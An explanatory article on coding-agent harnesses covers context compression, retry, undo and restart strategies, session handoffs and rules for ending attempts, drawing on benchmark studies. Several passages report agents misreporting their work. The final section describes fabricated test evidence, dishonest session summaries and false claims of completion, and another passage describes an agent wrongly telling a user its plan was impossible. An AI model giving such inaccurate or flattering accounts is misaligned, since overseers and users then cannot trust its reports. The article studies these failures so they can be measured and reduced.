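| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

In the smallest window, three other models also solved more tasks with the shortened record: Devstral went from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25. However, Lewis also made the harness with the shortened record correct some predictable mistakes in commands and warn the model when it repeated a failing command. These additions made no visible difference on either benchmark in the table at 262,144 tokens, but they may have helped in the small windows, where models had to reread files more often.

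Lewis's figures also show how much a small window hurts performance. At 20,480 tokens, shortening the record brought 29 more solutions, but the unmanaged harness with the large window solved 30 more than the small window did with shortening.

### Stubs or summaries?

Many commercial harnesses summarize because a summary should keep the important points, while a stub keeps nothing. In August 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared summarization with elision on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent as the harness. Elision kept the newest ten observations and replaced older ones with stubs. Summarization condensed 21 steps at a time and left the newest ten unchanged.

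| Model | Pass rate: full record | Elision | Summaries | Cost per task: full record | Elision | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
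| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Elision roughly halved the cost in four of the five configurations, and summaries were not consistently better. Only Gemini with reasoning performed significantly worse with either method. All of these models are much less capable than those of December 2026.

With Qwen3-Coder 480B, attempts also took 15% more steps with summaries than with the full record. The researchers suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. That would matter for recovery, since an agent that can't see how often an approach has failed has less reason to abandon it. But with Qwen3-32B, elision lengthened the attempts instead, so the explanation is uncertain.

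The best number of observations to keep depends on the harness. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent but sharply reduced the pass rate in OpenHands. Elision matched summarization there only after the researchers retuned the setting. They also tried a hybrid that elides first and summarizes after 43 steps. On 50 tasks, it cost 7% less than elision alone and 11% less than summarization alone, consistent with Fan and colleagues' later findings on staging.

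In November 2026, Belcak and colleagues tested an extreme form of summarization on stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol summarized their progress whenever the record reached a limit, then continued from the summary alone. On the coding benchmarks, the limit was between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks and 22 settings per model, the results ranged from 3.7 points below to 5.6 points above those with the full record.

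A further experiment restarted the agent from a summary after every action. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 70.0% with the full record, and scored 4.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 2.0 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the gap amounts to three tasks. The median attempt never needed more than 9,000 tokens of context at once. Frequent summaries are therefore not harmful in themselves, at least when a strong model writes them on tasks like these.

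### When shortening the record costs points

The clearest evidence that context compression can do harm comes from ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a whole program. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied desktop agents) added compression to mini-SWE-agent, and the score fell by 4.86 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their module moves very large outputs to files and leaves a short preview, then shortens older messages, then summarizes if the record is still over the limit. It had a budget of 350,000 tokens and kept the newest 20 messages.

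Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to the task. An agent on ProgramBench has to remember many details about how the original program behaves, and compression may remove some that it needs later. The agent could run the original again to recover them, but it would have to know which details were missing.

Most attempts probably never came close to the budget of 350,000 tokens. Without compression, Qwen3.7-Max received an average of about 38,000 tokens per step and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 71,000. If the input grew steadily, a typical attempt ended at around 76,000 or 142,000 tokens. Much of the drop in scores may therefore have come from the previews, or from compression that the agent itself requested. Agents with compression also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so they may have scored lower because they stopped too early, regardless of what they had forgotten.

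Liu and Han's results also raise doubt about whether preventing overflow helps much in a large window. With Qwen3.8-27B and a window of 131,000 tokens, 11 of 45 attempts at hard SWE-bench Verified tasks overflowed in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarize automatically, each lost at most one attempt this way. Yet mini-SWE-agent solved 17 tasks, about as many as the others (19 of the 43 scored attempts for Claude Code and 17 of 45 for OpenCode). Most of the overflows were on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed, so an attempt that uses up 131,000 tokens on a bug fix was often going badly anyway.

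A simple formula shows how all of these results can be true. Let *u* be the share of attempts that would overflow without management, *g* the net share of those that management turns into solutions, and *h* the net share of all other attempts that it spoils. Then

gain = *u* × *g* − (1 − *u*) × *h*

In small windows *u* is large and the first term dominates, as in Lewis's tight settings and Fan and colleagues' 32,000-token window. If *h* is close to zero, Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench figures imply that management rescued about 45% of the overflowing attempts at 32,000 tokens (35.7 / 78.7) and 31% at 128,000 (2.7 / 8.7). This may be because attempts that overflow a large window are on harder tasks. The Terminal-Bench figures do not show this decline (16% and 23%), but they come from only 89 tasks. In Liu and Han's comparison *u* was 24%, but *g* was apparently close to zero.

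On ProgramBench, *u* was probably small, so there was little to gain, and any harm to the other attempts directly lowered the score. The size of *h* depends on the task and on what the harness removes. A bug fix usually needs a few facts that the agent can find again in the code, while a whole program depends on many. How aggressively the harness compresses doesn't predict the harm by itself, since Belcak and colleagues compressed far more often than Hu and colleagues and lost less. Fan and colleagues varied the window, the method and the benchmark in one experiment, but not on ProgramBench, so this explanation of the losses there is plausible but untested.

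### An error message from step 10

The following case is hard for all three mechanisms. At step 10, the agent installs a library. The installer fails to build the library's fast, compiled part, so it falls back on a slow version and reports the error among several hundred lines of output. The installation still succeeds. At step 60, a test times out because of the slow version, but the model sees only the time-out and may well start to optimize its own code.

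If the record grows by 1,000 tokens per step, a staged harness with a 128,000-token window would not have removed anything by step 60. With a 64,000-token window, it would start removing old output at 38,400 tokens, so the output from step 10 would be gone before step 40.

*Elision* leaves the install command and a stub marking some hundreds of lines as missing. The stub includes a suggestion to run the command again, but a second run would probably show only that the library is already there. Elision also keeps whatever the model wrote at step 11. If the model noted that the compiled part had failed to build, the explanation is still in the input at step 60, but if it wrote "installation complete", the input is now misleading about the cause. Lewis's variant would keep the error if it appeared near the beginning or end of the output.

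*Recall* leaves the same stub with an identifier, and the model can retrieve the full error with one tool call. But it would first have to identify a possible link between a time-out and an apparently successful installation 50 steps earlier. Fan and colleagues measured low usage, which suggests that it seldom would.

*Summarization* leaves whatever the summarizing model thought worth keeping. A good summary would list the failed build under errors. However, the model writes it before anyone knows that a test will time out, and from that point of view the error looks harmless. *KVMem* (2026) puts this limit formally. A summary *C* is shorter than the history *H*, so there can be two different histories with the same summary:

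*C*(*H*<sub>1</sub>) = *C*(*H*<sub>2</sub>), although *H*<sub>1</sub> ≠ *H*<sub>2</sub>

If the build fails in *H*<sub>1</sub> and succeeds in *H*<sub>2</sub>, but both summaries read "installed the dependencies", the model gets the same input at step 60 even though the right diagnosis differs. The agent can still find the cause by checking which version of the library is installed, if it thinks to do so. *CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that a mostly correct summary makes this less likely, because the model assumes it has all the information and doesn't go back to the source. A stub at least shows the model that something is missing.

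When a harness combines elision with summarization, their order also matters. Fan and colleagues' algorithm replaces text with a stub before summarizing, so the summarizing model apparently receives only the stub and cannot include the build error in its summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues' hybrid gives the summarizing model the original text, which uses more tokens but avoids this problem.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a task may fail after context compression for unrelated reasons. To find out whether compression was the cause, one can resume the run many times from just before that point, with and without compressing the record. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) did this for one real session in *Wait...what was I doing?*. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B had settled on a solution but had stated the decision only in its reasoning. After the harness compressed the record,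 the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original plan was impossible.

Without compression, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 repetitions. The researchers tried three compression methods 35 times each. Their own method keeps everything the agent has written to the user, removes tool results and reasoning, and tells the model what kinds of content are missing. With it, the agent kept to the plan about twice as often as with a summary or another rule-based method that keeps only the agent's most recent text. Leaving out the explanation of what was missing made a smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. This is a single case, and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the result suggests that what the agent wrote about an error or a decision may be the most valuable part of the record to keep. That text also usually takes up far less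 room than the logs.

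## Repairing, undoing and starting again

After a failed run, an agent can repeat what it did, change something and carry on, return to an earlier state, or start over. These responses differ mainly in what they keep. An attempt has an environment (files, installed packages, databases, running programs) and a record, which the model receives as input. An agent or its harness can discard one and keep the other.

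| Response | Environment | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Retry unchanged | kept | kept |
| Repair in place | kept, with a change | kept |
| Undo | restored to a saved state | kept |
| Start afresh | usually restored, sometimes kept | cleared, sometimes replaced by notes |

**Retrying** makes sense when the cause of the failure may disappear by itself, as with an overloaded server. It takes one more run and some waiting. It can do harm if the first try partly succeeded. For example, a request may time out after the server has processed it, and a second request then creates a duplicate.

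Each failed retry also makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Suppose an agent is initially 80% sure that a fault is temporary, and a retry would succeed 70% of the time if it were. The probability that the fault is temporary falls to 55% after one failed retry and to 10% after three. It is therefore reasonable to retry a few times, but rarely a hundred.

**Repairing in place** keeps all the work done so far, so it suits cases where the current state is sound apart from one identifiable fault. But if the agent misdiagnoses the fault, each repair adds code that the agent has to work around in the next one.

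**Undoing** removes changes that rest on a mistake but keeps the model's record of what it tried. It also discards any good work the agent did after the saved state, so it helps to save often. Saving every version also helps when later work turns out worse. In a web design experiment, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude revise a page 5 to 15 times in response to criticism, and regularly preferred a middle version to the last. But undoing restores only what was saved. Git covers the files it tracks, a container snapshot covers the local disk, and neither covers a remote service.

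**Starting afresh** also clears the record, which helps when old errors and false assumptions keep steering the model back to the same approach. But the new session has to rediscover everything useful unless it receives notes, and those notes can pass on the old mistake.

### Four failures

| Failure | Retry | Repair | Undo | Start afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network time-out | usually right, after a pause | right if the address is wrong | pointless | wasteful |
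| Missing package | same error | right: install it | pointless | same error later |
| Wrong diagnosis, patched five times | same error | probably a sixth bad patch | right, with a new diagnosis | right if the model can't let go of the old one |
| Half-completed database migration | may make things worse | right after an inspection | right if a transaction or backup exists | dangerous without notes |

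Retrying does not always fix even a time-out. Many test environments have no internet access, and a download there will fail however often the agent repeats it. This may partly explain why agents in Snorkel AI's data recovered from so few failures to resolve a network address.

Too many reminders to think can delay a simple repair, such as installing a missing package. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a task where the testing program pytest was missing. An unassisted agent installed it. Another agent, whose harness added reminders to reconsider its actions, first tried to write alternative code and installed pytest only after further failures.

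As an example of a wrong diagnosis, suppose a test hangs because an earlier test never released a file lock, but the agent blames a slow database query. It adds an index, then a cache, then a longer time limit, then rewrites the query twice. The test still hangs, and the code now contains five unnecessary changes, any of which may have introduced a bug. The changes are easy to undo, but the failed attempts are useful evidence that the query isn't the cause, so the agent should write that down before it resets the code. If it still blames the query after the reset, it will probably make the same patches again.

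The migration is harder because version control can't undo changes to the database. Suppose a script adds a column to a table of 100,000 customers, copies each phone number into it in a new format, and then drops the old column. It crashes after copying 40,000 rows. `git reset` restores the script but leaves the database as it is. A plain retry fails immediately because the new column already exists. A repair that skips both adding the column and copying the numbers would drop the old column and destroy the 60,000 phone numbers that hadn't been copied.

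A good repair starts with counting the rows that have a new value. The agent then copies only the missing values, compares the totals and drops the old column last. While the old column is intact, the agent can also undo the change by deleting the new one. Once the script has dropped the old column, only a backup can bring it back, and restoring the whole database from a backup discards everything customers have changed since. If the script had run in a transaction, a database that supports transactions for such changes would have reversed them automatically after the crash. Starting again with a fresh agent that has no notes is the worst choice here, because it finds a tidy repository and a script that appears never to have been run, and runs it.

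### Who decides

The harness normally retries failed model calls without involving the model. If the model's server is overloaded or the connection drops, a typical harness waits and sends the same input again, doubling the wait each time. With a first wait of one second and a limit of five retries, it waits a total of 31 seconds before giving up. A fixed rule works here because the failed call changed nothing in the project and nothing was wrong with the input. If the server rejects the input as too long, sending it again will fail for the same reason, so the harness has to shorten it first.

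Rerunning failed code on the same data usually gives the same error. Choosing between a repair, a reset and a new start requires some understanding of the cause, so harnesses usually leave the choice to the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted agent service, in which Claude decides how to respond to some failures but not others. If the container in which Claude runs its code dies, the harness reports this to Claude as a failed tool call. If Claude decides to retry, the service sets up a new container. If the harness itself crashes, a new one starts without a decision from Claude, reads the session log, which the service stores separately, and resumes from the last event.

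Confusing the two kinds of failure leads to endless retries. A harness that applied its network rule to every nonzero exit code would keep running a broken test, and the model would never see the error it needs to fix. The model can also mistake a bug for a passing glitch. Retries at different levels multiply. If a download program tries three times, the harness runs it three times, and the model requests it five times, the server can receive 45 requests. The harness can prevent some of these by telling the model how many times it has already tried.

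Loops of this kind are fairly common. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had two software engineers review 257 failed attempts, and they attributed 26 of them mainly to repeated actions that made no progress. A harness can detect identical calls without interpreting them, but repetition alone doesn't show whether the agent is stuck or, for example, polling a server that is still starting up.

### Continuing from someone else's failure

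A failed attempt can leave both a damaged environment and a misleading record. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (August 2025) tested which does more harm. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the failures. Five stronger models then tried to finish those tasks from the state GPT-4o mini had left. They solved 11.2% on average, compared with 26.3% when they started from a clean environment in the original benchmark.

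Part of this drop could be a selection effect, because Recovery-Bench includes only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed. Letta also varied what the models received, and those results are more informative. The models did worse than in the original setting when they inherited only the environment, worse still when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full list. So the record of earlier actions hurt their performance, even though it contained information about what had gone wrong.

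This is a good argument for starting again after a weak agent has failed, but it applies less clearly to an agent's own failures, where the record also includes correct findings and successful repairs. The models were GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all far behind those of December 2026. GPT-5 solved only 20.2% of the original tasks but came first on Recovery-Bench, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability, though a ranking of five models is weak evidence.

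Two studies from October 2026 offer better ways to measure whether a state is recoverable. For desktop agents, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) pairs an error state with an earlier state that the agent should be able to reach. It checks a recovery by replaying the remaining actions of a successful attempt and seeing whether the task still succeeds. This tests the state itself, so an agent gets no credit just for dismissing an error message. The method requires actions with predictable effects, and the study keeps only sequences that succeed on every replay.

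*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks up to successive points, applies the benchmark's reference repair at each one and reruns the tests. It reports a recoverable share of 7.6% for the coding agent, against 87.4% for an agent doing telecom customer service. The coding figure depends heavily on what counts as a repair. A reference repair may fail only because the agent has already rewritten the same lines. Such a state can still be easy to undo, and resetting the files first would presumably make the repair work.

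### Does guidance beat another try?

Several systems give an agent advice after something goes wrong. Judging whether the advice helps requires knowing how often the agent would have succeeded by simply trying again, since a second attempt solves some tasks by luck. Meta's repair agent, described earlier, needed only four more tries, without any feedback, to solve about a quarter of the tasks that a single attempt would be expected to fail.

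In May 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested a system named PROBE in *Debugging the Debuggers*. PROBE records the details of a failed attempt, including tool calls, error messages, exit codes and signs of repetition. A language model uses this record to write a diagnosis, which must start from a concrete piece of evidence, such as a failed check. PROBE then applies fixed rules to determine whether the diagnosis can become advice for the next attempt. The rules exclude claims that the record doesn't support and prevent problems the agent can't solve, such as a platform outage, from becoming repair instructions.

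The advice has four parts: what to look at, what to do, how to verify the result and when to stop. In one case, an agent had to repair a cloud service whose registration page could not reach another service. The advice was to look at the service's configuration, compare two port numbers and correct a mismatch, send the registration request again, and not submit until the request succeeded. On its first attempt, the agent had submitted without checking that the request succeeded.

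The researchers used 257 failed attempts at three kinds of task: bug fixes from SWE-bench, office workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym, and cloud service faults from AIOpsLab. The same agent, based on Qwen3.5-Plus, retried each task once with the same budget. Before retrying, it received the evaluator's feedback alone, that feedback plus a summary of the failed attempt from one of two commercial-style monitoring setups, or PROBE's advice. The table shows how many tasks it then solved, calculated from the published rates.

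| Tasks | Failed at first | Evaluator's feedback only | AgentOps summary | LangSmith summary | PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 102 | 2 | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 106 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| AIOpsLab | 49 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 257 | 6 (2.3%) | 24 (9.3%) | 26 (10.1%) | 56 (21.8%) |

(The paper gives 9.34% as the LangSmith total, but its rates for the three kinds of task add up to 26 cases.)

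PROBE solved more than twice as many tasks as either summary, a difference too large to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the summaries and the diagnoses, so a stronger model doesn't explain the gain over the summaries. It may explain the gain over evaluator feedback alone, because Claude could contribute knowledge that Qwen lacked. The diagnosis took a median of three and a half minutes, which the researchers did not count toward the agent's budget.

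No group retried without feedback. The group that received only the evaluator's feedback comes closest, but its 2.3% looks low for a second attempt, and the feedback may have misled the agent. PROBE's 21.8% is probably higher than one plain retry would achieve, but it is unknown whether it is higher than several plain retries would achieve with the same resources as one retry plus a diagnosis.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' data support their conclusion that an accurate diagnosis isn't sufficient for recovery, but not their conclusion that it is necessary. When an attempt had failed because the agent didn't validate its work, PROBE's diagnosis matched the human reviewers' in 81 of 83 cases, but the next attempt succeeded in only 21. When the failure came from preparing or submitting the final patch, the diagnosis matched in 12 of 35 cases and the next attempt succeeded in 15, so at least three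 successes followed a diagnosis that didn't match. A reminder to check the patch before submitting may help even when the diagnosis is wrong.

PROBE works only after an attempt is over, whereas ToolPulse, a system Yang, Liu and Sun published in November 2026, intervenes during the attempt. Before a tool call, it can block an edit to a file the agent hasn't looked at. After a call, it can add a message to the observation, for example when the agent has made the same call three times in a row, or has hit the same error twice without changing anything in between. It also checks for longer repeating patterns.

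One experiment compared four kinds of message: a short reminder of what the agent was doing, a reminder with a standard suggestion, a reminder combined with the tool's output in a structured format, and specific advice from a second model. It ran SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B on 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java, for a total of 270 attempts per condition. The agents fixed the bug in 101 attempts without assistance, and in 105, 104, 99 and 103 attempts with the four kinds of message, respectively.

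These differences are no larger than expected by chance. With short reminders, for example, the agents solved 15 tasks they had failed without help and failed 11 they had solved without it. The study did not rerun the unassisted agents, but some results would differ between runs even if nothing had changed. Token use was also mostly indistinguishable from the baseline. So there is no evidence that ToolPulse does better than a single unassisted attempt, let alone better than giving the agent a second try.

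ToolPulse seemed to change what the agents did next. After 100 of 110 justified warnings about repeated errors, another model judged that the agent had made a substantive correction. The main experiment has no comparable figure for unassisted agents. In the pilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without help made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it moved on at the next step, so many of the corrections after a warning might have happened anyway. Even a real correction only gets the agent out of a loop, and the agent still has to find the bug.

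More elaborate advice from a second model did not work better than short reminders. Across all warnings that the researchers counted as justified, agents corrected themselves after 67.8% of the reminders and 56.1% of the second model's messages. The two percentages are hard to compare because the mix of warnings differed. With the second model, warnings about one kind of loop came nearly five times as often, mostly in unbroken series of up to 30 steps. Still, these results give no reason to prefer the second model, which costs more than a short reminder.

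The third approach is DARC, from *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers observe that coding agents already have compilers and tests to tell failures apart, while agents in many other fields learn only that they failed. DARC is meant to classify failures for those other agents. A model reads summaries of failed practice tasks and assigns one main type of failure to the whole family of tasks, rather than diagnosing each failure as it happens. This type determines which aids the agent may use from then on.

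The largest gains came in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DARC raised the success rate on 134 new tasks from 39.55% to 90.30%. The average number of steps fell from 35 to 17, so the gain did not come from more tries. It depended on both the diagnosis and a hand-built rule that ranked the permitted actions and showed only the best twelve. In a test of the two, the agent solved 38.81% of tasks with only the recovery instructions, 43.28% with only the rule and 88.81% with both. The rule was specific to household chores, so the result is weak evidence about software tasks.

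Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the diagnosis alone by running the agent with and without it. Both versions could try up to three aids in sequence, each from a clean restart, and stopped when the benchmark reported success. The agent solved 133 of the 134 tasks when the diagnosis narrowed the choice of aids, and 132 without it. The diagnosis reduced the number of sequences to search from 400 to 40, which saved work during development but did not measurably improve the success rate.

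These near-perfect scores also depend on a reliable signal for when to stop, which a coding agent rarely has unless the task comes with good tests. With the same signal and three independent tries, the unaided agent would solve 1 − 0.6045<sup>3</sup>, or 78%, of the tasks without any recovery method. The true figure would probably be lower, since an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks again, but the researchers didn't measure it.

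PROBE therefore has the best evidence of the three, but its advice seems to conflict with Recovery-Bench, where summaries of a failed attempt made results worse. One explanation is that a list of past actions leads the model to continue along the same path, while a diagnosis identifies something specific to change. But ordinary summaries also helped in the PROBE experiment, so the results may differ because of the models, who wrote the summary, or the state of the environment. No experiment has varied these one at a time.

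### What passes between sessions

Even when nothing has failed, a harness can start a new session if the work doesn't fit into one context window. The new session has no memory of the old one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes what went wrong when Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a copy of the claude.ai website this way. The model tried to do everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that much of the site existed and declare the job done.

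Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session prepare files for the later ones. It writes a script that sets up the environment, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing, and then makes a first git commit. Each later session works toward the goal in small steps, updates the files and leaves the code in a state that someone else could build on. According to AI Engineer (2026), the list is in JSON, a structured format, because models were less likely to overwrite it.

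Each of these files helps with a different kind of recovery. The commit history holds exact earlier versions of the code, so a session can undo a change that broke something. It usually doesn't explain why an approach failed, and it may not contain the failed approach at all. The progress file can hold reasons and next steps, but only those a model wrote down. Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a vendor's summary of Anthropic's design, calls information in such files lossless. That is true of committed code, but a progress report can be incomplete or wrong, like any other summary. The feature list shows what remains to be done, provided that sessions mark a feature as passing only after testing it.

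Karpathy's *autoresearch* adds a table of results. Its instructions tell the agent to record every experiment, including those it discards and those that crash, and to keep the table out of git. The agent resets the code after each unsuccessful experiment, so if the table were committed, the reset would also erase the record of the failure, and the agent might try the same idea again.

All of this assumes that the saved state matches what ran. During an overnight session, another program, such as a second agent working in the same folder or an editor that reformats files, could change `train.py` after the agent's commit and before the training job starts. The score would then belong to code that no commit contains. If the score were good, the agent would keep a commit that can't reproduce it and compare every later experiment against that false record. The agent could also reject an idea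 it never tested because the changed code scored badly. A harness can guard against this by comparing the file's hash with that of the committed version before and after each job, or by running each job in its own copy of the folder.

Anthropic later revised its design, as InfoQ (2026) reported in April. The company had cleared the record between sessions instead of summarizing it because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish prematurely when it seemed close to the limit of its context window, and summaries did not fix this. Starting a new session with a handoff file did, but it used more tokens and added delay and complexity. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and let one session run through the whole project with automatic summaries.

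The new design kept the files because its three agents (a planner, a builder and a tester) communicate through them. The files also protect against problems that a better model can't prevent, such as a crashed machine. But both posts report engineering experience rather than experiments that removed one file at a time and measured the result. A progress file or feature list plausibly helps an agent recover, but how much each contributes is unknown.

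## Deciding when an attempt is over

An agent can end its work too early, keep going long after it has stopped making progress, or claim a success it hasn't achieved. The harness's rule for ending an attempt partly determines which of these errors is most likely. In Codex and OpenCode, an attempt ends when the model sends a reply without a tool call. Mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent wait for an explicit submission instead, as Zarzycki notes. Harnesses usually add limits on steps, time or tokens, and some also stop an attempt when they detect a loop.

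| How the attempt ends | Who decides | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Reply without a tool call | the model, sometimes by accident | stopping too early, claiming success falsely |
| Explicit submission | the model | claiming success falsely, or going on if the model never submits |
| Limit on steps, time or tokens | the harness | going on uselessly if the limit is loose, losing good work if it is tight |
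| Loop detection | the harness | ending a legitimate wait, missing loops in which the calls vary |

In practice, the model usually decides when an attempt is over. Liu and Han counted how attempts at 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks ended in the first evaluation of 16 pairings of model and harness. In 377 of the 400 failed attempts, the model stopped on its own, either too early or with a wrong fix. The other 23 ended at a limit or with a harness error, and only one of them reached the 300-step limit.

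### Stopping too early

Some attempts end early by accident. One task in Zarzycki's comparison of small models was a feature request for the genomics program samtools, phrased as a question. In Codex, gpt-oss-20B answered with advice on how to use the program. The reply contained no tool call, so the attempt ended. Codex's general instructions tell the model to resolve issues autonomously, whereas SWE-agent adds to the request itself an explicit instruction to change the code. A harness that requires explicit submission can also treat such a reply as a mistake and call the model again.

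A to-do list can keep a weak model working for longer. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model maintains a plan through the `update_plan` tool. For any task of about three steps or more, it must write the plan before doing anything else. Each update replaces the whole list, with exactly one item marked as in progress. The harness shows the model the current list before every step but doesn't store old copies in the record. The researchers ran SWE-bench Verified with and without the tool and its instructions.

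| Model | Ended without an edit: no plan | With plan | Pass rate: no plan | With plan | Cost per task: no plan | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 68.6% | 27.8% | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 15.6% | 24.4% | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 1.4% | 2.4% | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

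Without a plan, the smallest model's median attempt lasted five steps, and 58.4% of its attempts ended while it was still looking for the code to change. With a plan, the median rose to 40 steps. The share of attempts that reached an edit grew by about 41 percentage points, but the pass rate grew by only 11.6 points, so most of the additional attempts that reached an edit still failed. The plan did not help the 120B model, which ended more attempts without an edit when it had one.

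The two strongest models rarely stopped too early, and for them planning mainly removed repeated checks after the last edit. The median attempt fell from 108 steps to 74 for the largest Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, and the cost fell by about 30%. Their pass rates also dropped slightly, but the drops could be due to chance. The saving varied more on Terminal-Bench, from about 40% for Mistral to under 4% for the largest Nemotron model.

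Fan and colleagues tested only one version of the plan, with all its parts together, so it is unclear why it works. Unfinished items on the list may make the model less likely to give a final reply, or the instruction to begin with a tool call may be enough to get a weak model past its first steps.

A harness can also treat a reply that was cut off as the end of an attempt. A single reply usually has a length limit, separate from the context window. In Liu and Han's experiment, OpenCode's limit was 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached it in the middle of its reasoning. A reply cut off there contains no tool call, so a harness that checks only for tool calls would treat it as a final answer.

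On 447 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended with a reply cut off at the length cap, and 33 of them failed. In 32, the model had not changed anything in the project. With Claude Code, the same model reached the cap in 52 attempts, but the harness prompted it to continue, and only one attempt ended at the cut-off reply. Claude Code's attempts with a cut-off reply passed 69% of the time, compared with 79% for its other attempts.

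Liu and Han tested whether giving OpenCode the same prompt would help. They reran 41 tasks on which OpenCode had failed with a cut-off reply or an unchanged project, twice with the prompt and twice without. The pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the new attempts never reached the cap, so the harness sent the prompt in only 15% of them.

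These results suggest that OpenCode failed some tasks because its replies were cut off, since a second try solved more than half of them even without the prompt. If the 33 failed attempts had succeeded at that rate, OpenCode would have solved about 20 more tasks, closing roughly half its gap with Claude Code. But the results don't show that the prompt saved Claude Code's attempts. Model interfaces normally report whether a reply hit the cap, so a harness could also repeat the call.

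### Going on uselessly

Longer limits help only if the agent is still making progress. In two evaluations on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B ran out of time in 12 attempts, most of them at a limit of 96 minutes. When Liu and Han raised the limit to ten hours, no attempt ran out of time, but the agent solved only 32 of 89, up from 31. An attempt that runs out of time can still pass, because the benchmark tests whatever the agent has left in the project. In the first evaluation, three of the nine attempts that reached the limit passed.

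A loop detector tries to end attempts that have stopped making progress. Fan and colleagues' version works like this:

1. After each tool call, the harness compares the tool's name and arguments with those of the previous call. If they are identical down to the last byte, the streak grows by one. Otherwise it starts again at one.
2. When the streak reaches five, the harness adds a reminder to the model's input, once per streak. If the calls keep failing, the reminder tells the model to read the error and try a different command. If they succeed, it points out that the model already has the result and should move on.
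3. When the streak reaches eight identical failing calls, the harness ends the attempt.

The detector never ends an attempt over repeated calls that succeed. An agent can therefore keep polling a server, but it can also reread the same file until it reaches the 300-step limit. Permission denials don't count as failures either, so an agent that keeps requesting a forbidden command gets one reminder and can then continue.

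The detector also misses loops in which the agent retries the same idea with different arguments. Suppose an agent believes a hanging test is just slow and runs it with a time limit of 60 seconds, then 120, 300 and 600. Each call differs from the one before, so the streak never gets past one. In a real case from Zarzycki's data, the gpt-oss model kept requesting the missing `apply_patch` tool, sometimes with a different patch each time, and each new patch would have reset the count.

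A looser rule that ignored the arguments would create false alarms, such as flagging an agent that reads a long file page by page. Comparing error messages instead would catch the `apply_patch` requests, which were always refused with the same message, but error messages often contain details that change, such as a time or a line number. No simple comparison can detect when two different repairs rest on the same wrong diagnosis, which was the most wasteful pattern in the failed attempts Zhao and colleagues studied. Fan and colleagues kept the simple detector on throughout their experiments, so how much even that helps is unknown.

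### Claiming success falsely

When a model writes that the tests pass, the harness has no other evidence that they do. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence in 26% of failed attempts, but newer models appear to report their work more honestly. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes a test from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, in which models had to describe a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 4.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Both system cards report Anthropic's own measurements.

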